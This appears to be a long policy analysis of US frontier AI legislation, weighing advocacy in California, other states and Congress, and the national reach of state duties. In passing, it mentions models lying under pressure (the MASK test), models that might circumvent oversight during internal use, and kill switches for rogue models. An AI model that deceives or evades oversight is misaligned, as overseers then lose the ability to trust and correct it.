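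Republican state legislators can support an AI safety law without treating it as a partisan cause, which gives some grounds for hope. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. After Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it to voters neutrally, as modeled on California's and New York's laws. It is less clear whether Republicans in Congress would resist their own leaders to protect such laws.

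New York's vote is weaker evidence of support for AI regulation than its margin suggests. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives a Senate margin of 58 to 1, but the vote was on the bill that brought the act closer to California's law and cut its penalties, so a senator who wanted less regulation had good reason to support it.

More state laws may also make preemption more likely. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the spread of bills like SB 53 has made congressional Republicans and the AI lobby determined to override them. Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that the growing number of state rules was a reason for Congress to act promptly. He told the committee that many states were importing European-style regulation. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, before any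 state had a frontier law in force, so that vote can't show that such laws protect one another.

The subjects that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states regulate may matter more. If Republican-led states keep passing chatbot laws but no frontier laws, Congress could exempt chatbot laws from a preemption bill and override frontier laws with little political resistance. A frontier law in even one or two Republican-led states would make that harder. On this reasoning, a group that enters a second state mainly to prevent preemption should prefer one like Utah or Texas to another Democratic stronghold, even though it is less likely to pass a bill there.

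### The patchwork objection

Opponents of state regulation say that each additional law makes compliance harder. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise AI companies, say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act adds to an emerging patchwork.

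R Street also complains that states copy one another's ideas before anyone knows whether they work. In 2025 California's legislature amended a law on labels for AI-generated content, and Newsom soon asked it to fix the amended law because of unintended consequences and threats to privacy. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

That example has nothing to do with frontier safety, and R Street itself says the patchwork is several separate patchworks. The frontier laws are unusually uniform. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely mirrors the other two. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach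 it calls "reverse federalism." A large developer can write one framework, meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere and hire one auditor, which is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* defends state laws more broadly. It examined state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for Congress. Because it covers AI laws of every kind, it is less informative about frontier rules than the three statutes are.

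But states that copy a law also copy its mistakes. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally leaves out the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. Anyone who wants to close this gap in all three states has to persuade each legislature, or New York's new office and the legislatures of California and Illinois.

The patchwork objection is stronger against rules on how companies build their models. In Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Kevin Frazier compares such rules with California's requirements for pig farming. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, but training a second frontier model to suit one state would cost about a billion dollars. A change made for that state therefore reaches everyone who uses the model. Frazier worries that contradictory state laws could thwart the technology.

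None of the three current laws specifies how a company must train a model, so the problem has not yet arisen. It could soon, because Newsom's November proposals include state-set safety standards and a cap on recursive self-improvement. If California and New York adopted conflicting standards of that kind, the companies would have a much better case for preemption than they have now. Stronger rules therefore make the several-state strategy harder to carry out, because the groups in different capitals have to agree on the text and keep legislators from changing it.

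### What another state's law adds

Frazier's argument also supports putting California first. If a company can't sensibly build one model for California and another for everyone else, one state with strict requirements may be enough. SB 53 already applies to the same few companies as the New York and Illinois laws. A fourth law with the same text would give supporters another backup and another attorney general to enforce it, but it would add very little to what the companies must do. A small team with a year to spend would probably achieve more by strengthening California's law than by working on a fourth, provided SB 53 is reasonably secure.

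New York and Illinois show that another state can add to California's law rather than just copy it. Both require incident reports 12 days sooner than California does. New York also has a regulator that can write new rules, and Illinois requires audits. Advocates had tried and failed to get audits into California's SB 53, so the work in Illinois achieved something that work in California had not.

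California may soon catch up with Illinois. Rubio-Licht reported that the November proposals include mandatory third-party oversight. If the legislature passes that requirement in 2027 and it takes effect in January 2028, it would begin about when the first Illinois audits do. But the California proposals are not yet law, and working in several states is meant to insure against their failure by having a requirement like the one Illinois has already enacted.

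Some of the benefit may spread to other states without further legislation. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could be used to share confidential safety reports securely. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn about an incident, though it could not punish a company for failing to report one.

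Working in several states also lets a group oppose more bills. In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill with a similar name. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making certain agreements with a federal agency. If another state passed such a bill, victims there could find it harder to sue, regardless of California's law. A group with all its staff in Sacramento might notice such a bill too late to stop it, so there is a case for paying someone to watch the other capitals even if nobody is drafting bills there.

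## The case for putting Washington first

Two groups want advocates to concentrate on Congress and the federal agencies, for different reasons. One wants a strong federal law because it thinks only the national government has the powers the problem requires, and its members can be content for California to keep its own rules. The other wants a federal law mainly to replace state laws. Because both ask for a "federal standard," a legislator can learn very little from that phrase about which bill a lobbyist would support.

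Some people support both state and federal legislation. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the strictest state bill. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign it in 2024, Wiener said he would welcome strong federal legislation that preempted it, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Kohler, 2024).

### What SB 53 would lack as a federal law

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a memo that Congress should not adopt SB 53 as the national standard. ARI considers the law a good first step toward transparency but finds four things missing.

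The first is verification, since the Attorney General has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion to learn of a broken commitment. ARI cites the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that Newsom commissioned. The report concluded that transparency alone was insufficient, and pointed to the tobacco companies, which misled the public about evidence already available.

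SB 53 also lacks standards. ARI says a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that has made a serious commitment can drop it by publishing a new version of its framework. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model people are already using. ARI wants federal agencies to set minimum safety measures, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments.

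Federal law is harder to update than state law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update SB 53 when it becomes outdated. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when its members broadly agree on the change. ARI concludes that a federal law must let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what a safety framework must contain, and which incidents companies must report.

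Finally, SB 53 gives nobody the power to respond to an emergency. ARI wants federal experts to plan for an imminent catastrophe and to have the legal authority to act when one occurs.

This is a strong argument against copying SB 53 into federal law, but a weaker one for moving staff out of Sacramento, because states can supply most of what ARI asks for. Illinois already requires audits, New York has an office that can write new rules, and Newsom's November proposals include safety standards and emergency shutdown orders. ARI's point about updating even favors the states, since a mistake could last much longer in federal law than in California law.

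### Powers that no state has

The federal government has some powers that California can't give itself through legislation, such as access to classified intelligence. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' summaries of such risks but has no weapons laboratories or spy agencies to help check them.

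Federal intelligence officials are already involved in AI policy. In October the White House put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In early December the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. No state has an agency with comparable expertise to assess those disclosures.

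The federal government also controls exports, and the Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips American companies may sell abroad. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that when the Trump administration allowed some sales to China, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would make Congress review the licenses. California could not grant those licenses or require that review. Export controls matter for any plan to slow AI down, because American companies will resist limits more strongly if they expect Chinese competitors to catch up.

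The federal government also makes agreements with other countries. The Constitution forbids states to enter treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for any other binding agreement with a foreign power. California can sign statements of cooperation, as it has on climate, but it can't commit the United States to a limit on AI development. For this sort of reason, *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, asks the federal government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, members of Congress responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

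These powers are a good reason to have somebody in Washington, but not quite a reason to spend the year on a bill, because the executive branch can already use most of them without new legislation. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But a later order can undo this one, so a statute would give the auditors a more secure position.

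A federal law would also need people to carry it out. Commenting on OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questioned the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, who would have to start from nearly nothing. With only about five frontier companies to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones.

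### The argument for one national rule

The R Street Institute, which favors limited regulation, belongs to the second group. Its *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, published in 2025 while SB 53 was pending, treats the California effect as a danger to the national market. Almost 50 AI bills were before California's legislature at the time. R Street warned that if Congress did nothing, one state's legislature would set the rules for the country's AI industry. It wanted Congress to set baseline safety standards and let developers experiment within them if they committed to transparent reporting and auditing.

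Parts of this argument no longer apply to SB 53. R Street worried that a small change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, a large sum for a startup with about $55,000 a month to spend. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. R Street also complained that the Attorney General would decide later who counted as a large developer, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

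OpenAI made a different argument against SB 1047 in 2024. It said that a bill about national security risks, such as the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, was more a matter for the federal government than for a state. Kohler reports this alongside the industry's broader complaint that the bill would hamper innovation.

OpenAI was right that federal agencies know more about these weapons, but that doesn't mean states should stay out. California can require a company to publish its safety plan and report incidents without knowing any military secrets, much as a state can inspect a chemical plant whose products could be used in a weapon. The argument is stronger against a rule that would have state officials decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they would lack the best evidence. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since SB 1047 would have regulated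 it and there was no federal frontier law to take the bill's place.

In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed a compromise in which states would treat companies that follow national and global guidelines as complying with state law. SB 53 adopted a narrow version of the idea for incident reports. R Street welcomed the letter as a possible first step but thought Congress would have to go further.

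### The legitimacy objection

R Street's title states a complaint about democracy that applies even if California's rules are good. California elects 52 of the 435 members of the U.S. House, so roughly seven in eight Americans live in other places and can't vote for the state's government. If a California law changes a model that everyone uses, a voter in Ohio has to live with the result but can't vote the officials responsible out of office.

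One reply is that states routinely regulate companies that do business within their borders, and that this often affects people elsewhere. Kohler notes that more than a dozen states passed broad privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. California is also not the only state that wants to affect frontier development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought that month to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Californians and Floridians have equally little say over each other's officials.

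This shows that the practice is normal, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A state privacy law can apply only to that state's residents, while a limit on training affects everyone who would have used the model. The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. SB 53 mostly gives other states more information about AI companies and burdens them very little. A cap on recursive self-improvement could delay medical and scientific advances for the whole country and affect its position relative to China. Supporters of the cap think it could also save everyone's lives. Either way, the decision is important to the whole country, and only California's voters would be represented in making it.

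The other reply is that Congress can override California whenever it likes and has had a chance to do so, but its inaction is only weak evidence of consent. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but that proposal offered nothing in exchange for the state rules, so the vote was hardly an endorsement of California's approach. Congress also often fails to act even when most of its members want something done, because a bill needs the agreement of both chambers and usually the president.

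I would give more weight to a third consideration, which is that the decision has to be made by someone.

Until Congress acts, the alternative to a California rule is usually a decision by company executives, whom voters in other states didn't elect either. A legislature that represents about 40 million people is a better substitute for a national decision than a company board. It is still a substitute, so people who object to one state deciding for the country have a reason to write state laws that give way to an equally strong federal law.

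Voters outside California may also want strict AI rules. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers mattered a great deal to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Both results make it less likely that most of the country would object to strict rules, though neither shows approval of a particular California law.

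### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the testing and whether the government sets the standard.

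| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) |
| Stage | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft released 2 December |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
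| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with early emergency powers |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, developed it from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it in July with four cosponsors, two from each party. That version required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo third-party audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases.

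The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) closely follows parts of the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Advocates who hoped SB 53 would serve as a draft for Congress therefore got part of what they wanted within a year.

The July bill went much further than SB 53 on emergencies. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes orders by the Commerce Secretary against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But the bill would also have limited the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

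The July version barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the earlier draft, which had similar terms, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Trahan's November revision sets a federal floor instead, and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The change satisfies the first group of Washington supporters but removes what the second group wanted. That may be one reason Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

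Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim says this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He also favored independent monitors inside AI companies.

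Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, so the act would also cover systems that are never released. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could require a company to set and respect limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim reads this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This provision is the closest federal counterpart to the cap in Newsom's proposals.

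The act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own," according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs described it as a minimum standard rather than a maximum.

The SAFE AI Act would supply all four things that ARI found missing from SB 53, at least on paper. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028. Any ordinary California bill passed in the 2027 session would take effect six months earlier. For people who expect the critical period to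 come in 2027, the emergency power is nearly the only part of the act that matters.

### Can any of them pass?

The midterm elections improved the prospects of all three bills. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report, and will control both chambers from January. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would have to persuade four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

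Trump's position is hard to predict. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax," and on September 29 he signed a safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. Some other Republicans are more consistently interested in AI safety. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that go rogue. A bipartisan kill-switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

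Congress's record in 2026 is less encouraging. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. A group working in Washington may therefore have to spend part of its time opposing parts of bills it otherwise supports.

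The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, which takes some time but also gives them an easy opportunity to change the text.

### Influence over the text

In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong post from 18 November, ethanelasky argues that safety researchers are neglecting the chance to influence federal AI legislation. The post describes people in the San Francisco Bay Area who end conversations about competition between AI companies by agreeing that more regulation is needed, as if they had no influence over what it would be. Frontier AI bills get less public attention and are less partisan than most issues, so their final wording is still undecided. Congressional staff often write the text themselves, and many of them want to learn about AI but don't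 know whom to trust.

The post gives an example of wording that could do harm. People involved in drafting told ethanelasky that independent verification organizations might have to be for-profit companies, wait for a set period before hiring anyone from a frontier developer, or refuse money from funders with ties to one. Conditions like these could exclude METR and other established evaluators, and a developer could then defend itself by saying it had used a government-approved assessor. This is secondhand evidence from private conversations, and the post doesn't say which bill the conditions were for. But the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent verification organizations, so the rules on who qualifies would largely determine how good the testing was. The SAFE AI Act relies less on these organizations because the government would do the testing.

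Ethanelasky also wants advocates to have an ambitious bill ready in case a serious incident suddenly makes Congress willing to act, as the 11 September 2001 attacks did before it passed the PATRIOT Act. This fits Jurkovic's view that lobbying Washington becomes promising only after an incident much worse than the Hugging Face breach. A group that started drafting only after such an incident would probably be too late.

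However, none of these federal bills is law. A group could spend a year improving the definition of an auditor in a bill that never gets a vote. In California, SB 53 is already in force, and the next governor has promised to move quickly on a stronger law. Hashim, who is enthusiastic about the federal bills, concedes that one Republican backer does not mean a bill will pass.

This reply matters less when the work takes little time, because even a small chance of improving a national law is worth a few hours. Reading the bills, writing a memo of up to three pages and meeting a staff member, as ethanelasky recommends, takes several hours. Offices give priority to their own constituents, and Schiff, Jacobs and Obernolte all represent California, so a group based there can do some of this work without moving anyone to Washington.

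Moving a full-time employee is a harder decision. Suppose a federal law would do three times as much good as the California law the group could work on. Washington is then the better choice only if the employee would raise the federal bill's chance of passing by more than a third as much as they would raise the California bill's. Unless it has unusually good access to Republicans, a small safety group may struggle to do that, because the federal bill's passage may depend on a handful of Republican senators and the president.

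## Whether California duties bind frontier developers nationwide

California has no authority to govern the rest of the country. But when a company changes its product or procedures to satisfy California, people elsewhere may get the change too. Whether they do depends on how much power the state has over the company and how easily the company can limit the change to California.

### Customers and courts

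California has two sources of leverage over AI companies. One is its customers, because the state can require companies to follow a rule if they want to do business there. A company that dislikes the rule can leave the market, but leaving is expensive. For example, a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, all of it American and spread evenly by population, would lose nearly $60 million a year by leaving California, far more than it costs to write a safety framework.

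The other source is the company's presence in the state. If a company has its headquarters, staff and assets in California, a state court can order its executives to stop doing something, call its employees as witnesses and collect a judgment from its property. According to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state. For both reasons, Tran expects SB 53 to influence companies nationwide.

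California has leverage over any developer that sells to Californians, wherever the company is based, for as long as they keep buying the product. If the developer also has a presence in the state, that leverage extends to work that customers never see, though the company can weaken this additional leverage by moving.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require a developer to be located in California to be covered. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and doesn't require that party to be in California either. Illinois, by contrast, ties one of its rules to its territory by barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file, according to METR's (2026) comparison of frontier AI laws. California's wording is broader, but a court still needs jurisdiction over the company, and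 the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate conduct in others.

### One model, two rules

Suppose a company offers one chatbot to 100 million Americans, about 12 million of them in California, and California adopts two rules. One requires the company to test before release whether the model can help people make biological weapons, and to publish the results. The other bars the chatbot from acting as a therapist.

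The testing rule applies to the model. The company runs the tests once, on the model that all 100 million people will use, and people in any state can read the results. Limiting the rule to California would save money only if the company had a separate, untested model for everyone else, and a second model would cost far more than the tests. A duty to publish a safety framework works the same way.

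The therapy rule applies to conversations. The company can tell roughly where its users are by their billing addresses and internet connections, so it can give the chatbot an extra instruction, or run an extra filter, for Californians only, without changing anything for the other 88 million people. Nevada, Illinois and Utah already restrict AI in mental health services, and a company can obey those laws without changing what it offers in other states. California can't count on a company adopting one national policy, though it may prefer to because separate versions are a nuisance.

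Companies already offer different versions of a model to different users. In its December framework, xAI (2025) said that it might limit a model's full functionality to trusted parties and offer different features in its mobile apps than in its products for businesses. A company that can do this can also offer different versions in different states.

A rule that a model must *pass* a test before release may not bind a developer nationwide. The company would still run the test only once, but if the model failed and the rule covered only releases in California, the company could withhold the model there and sell it in the other 49 states. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the European Union, a much larger market than California, because it found the regulators there unpredictable. A testing duty therefore gives the whole country information, but a release standard protects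 the whole country only if the developer would rather fix the model than give up the California market.

### Placing the duties on the scale

| Duty | What it attaches to | Can a company confine it to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer's frontier models | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Each new or substantially modified model | No |
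| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Anything the company says on the subject | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Incidents involving its models, wherever they happen | No, though the reports go to California |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Models used inside the company | No, though only California officials receive the summaries |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who work on these risks | Largely, by employing them elsewhere |
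| Obey a shutdown order (proposed) | Service to Californians, or the model itself | Yes for service, no for the model itself |
| Respect a limit on recursive self-improvement (proposed) | Research inside the company | Depends on how legislators write it |

Most of SB 53 has a largely national effect, because it regulates documents and a company needs only one set of them for the whole country. Incident reports are less useful to people in other states, who can't read them. The law allows California officials to pass the reports to the federal government but doesn't require it.

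The whistleblower protections depend on where an employee works. METR reads them as covering California-based employees, so a risk researcher at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state would have to rely on other laws.

A developer could easily obey an order to stop serving Californians, and its effects could easily be limited to California. Ordering the developer to stop running a model altogether would protect everyone, but the computers may be in Texas or Virginia, where California officials can't shut them down. The officials would have to get a court order against the company and enforce it through its people and property in California.

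A limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still, because the AI systems involved may never go on sale. If the legislature forbids the research only within California, a company can move the work to an office in New York. The legislature could instead forbid a company to sell models in California while exceeding the limit anywhere, but that would regulate research done entirely outside the state, so it carries more legal risk. Ziosi and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as a problem that California has yet to address.

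### What developers published in the first year

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI dated its framework 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and stated in it that the document complied with the California act. Meta published a revised framework on 8 April 2026, Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April, and OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Google and OpenAI already had published safety policies when the law took effect, so the later dates don't show that they broke it in the meantime.

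The companies describe these documents as covering their frontier models in general. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to every model that meets the California act's definition of a frontier model. It makes one OpenAI subsidiary responsible for complying with the act "for covered models in the United States." xAI wrote its December framework for its AI models "such as Grok," and Anthropic says its own explains how it manages risks "for our frontier models." Google updated the framework it already used for the whole company instead of writing a separate compliance document, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes with approval.

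This is good evidence that companies treat SB 53's main duty as national. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 caused their actions, because European rules also gave them reason to act. The EU's AI Act covers models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 sets as its threshold, and the EU could begin enforcing its duties for those models on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the EU's code of practice, which also calls for a safety framework. Anthropic and xAI published theirs just before California's deadline, so SB 53 fairly clearly influenced them. For the documents published in April and May, we can't easily separate California's influence from the EU's.

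California probably made more difference to what the public can read. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. Under the European code, a company shares its framework with regulators and has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI uses a single document as its California framework and as the public summary of its European one.

xAI's next revision shows how little the law fixes the content. The December version contained two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI (2026)) has neither number and doesn't name the California act. It uses European terms and adds harmful manipulation, a risk that the European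 code covers and SB 53 does not. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes it with a justification.

### What changed from the voluntary policies

The legislature recognized in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. The policies were poor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found that a company adopting every best practice of its peers would reach 54 percent, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

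Some of the frameworks have since improved. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework significantly more rigorous than the old one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now covers loss of control along with chemical, biological and cyber risks. Google raised its security standard against insiders and well-resourced attackers. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that the fuller frameworks of all five developers still had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

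The larger change is that a company that breaks a promise in its compliance framework now breaks California law, even if the only people affected live elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The accusation concerned the model's release rather than its effects on Californians.

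Anthropic and OpenAI have limited this change by keeping two documents each. Anthropic's compliance framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company with two documents can weaken the voluntary one without breaking its compliance framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more starting in February 2026. The number of revisions shows how freely a company can change a document it isn't legally bound to follow, though it doesn't show that the policy got weaker.

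SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to the voluntary policies. A company may change its policy but may not mislead people about what it is doing.

### Developers and models that SB 53 misses

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model without taking on those duties. A company that first passes the threshold during 2026 becomes a large developer only in 2027. The law firm Steptoe says that affiliates could include major investors. But under the statute an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it, or be under common control with it, so a minority investor wouldn't normally count. Legislators acknowledged in the act that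 smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further legislation.

SB 53 covers foreign developers that meet its thresholds, but California may have little leverage over them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral in France and Zhipu and MiniMax in China among companies that had promised a safety framework but had not published one by late 2025. That doesn't show they would ignore SB 53, which wasn't yet in force and might not cover them.

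The hardest case for California is a foreign company that has no office in the state and gives its model away for anyone to download. California has no sales to cut off and no property to seize, and people who have downloaded the model can keep running it on their own computers whatever happens to the company.

**Companies in other states** are much easier to reach. Microsoft is based in Washington state, but it has offices and many customers in California, so its out-of-state headquarters alone doesn't exempt it from California's courts.

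SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but the public learns less about them. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or testing doesn't count.

The companies have also interpreted their duties for models used internally differently. OpenAI applies its process to internal models "in some cases," when there is a risk that the model will circumvent oversight. In December, xAI promised to review such risks before any extensive internal rollout.

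A company can't avoid SB 53 by training its models in another state, because the law counts computing power without regard to where the computers are. xAI trains its models in Memphis, Tennessee, and still published a framework for California.

### Would the companies leave?

Companies and their allies have warned that strict rules would drive the industry out of California. In 2024 OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The following year OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 53, which they said would stifle innovation and require duplicate reporting. The bill passed, and all three published new or revised frameworks within five months of its taking effect. When the Attorney General allowed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, he said the company had committed to staying in California.

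Technology companies do sometimes leave California, so a threat to leave can be real, and legislators may worry about lost jobs and taxes even if the company would remain subject to state law. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, and gave a California law about pupils' gender identity as a reason.

Moving, though, makes little sense as a way to escape SB 53. A company that moved its headquarters to Austin would still meet the definition of a frontier developer and would still have customers in California. To escape the state's reach, it would have to give up those customers and close its California offices, just to avoid publishing some documents that it largely publishes already. Threats to leave over the current law therefore have very little credibility.

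A cap on recursive self-improvement would give companies a stronger reason to leave California than SB 53 did. A company that believed the cap would make it lose its lead over competitors might spend a great deal to avoid it. It would only need to move the researchers whose work the cap restricted, and they could go to an existing office in another state and use the same data centers. Many would not want to leave the Bay Area, and competitors would try to hire them, but a threat to move them would still be more plausible than any threat companies made about SB 53. We can learn little from 2026 about how companies would respond to a cap, since SB 53 didn't require them to give up anything they badly wanted to do.

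### What Sacramento can impose

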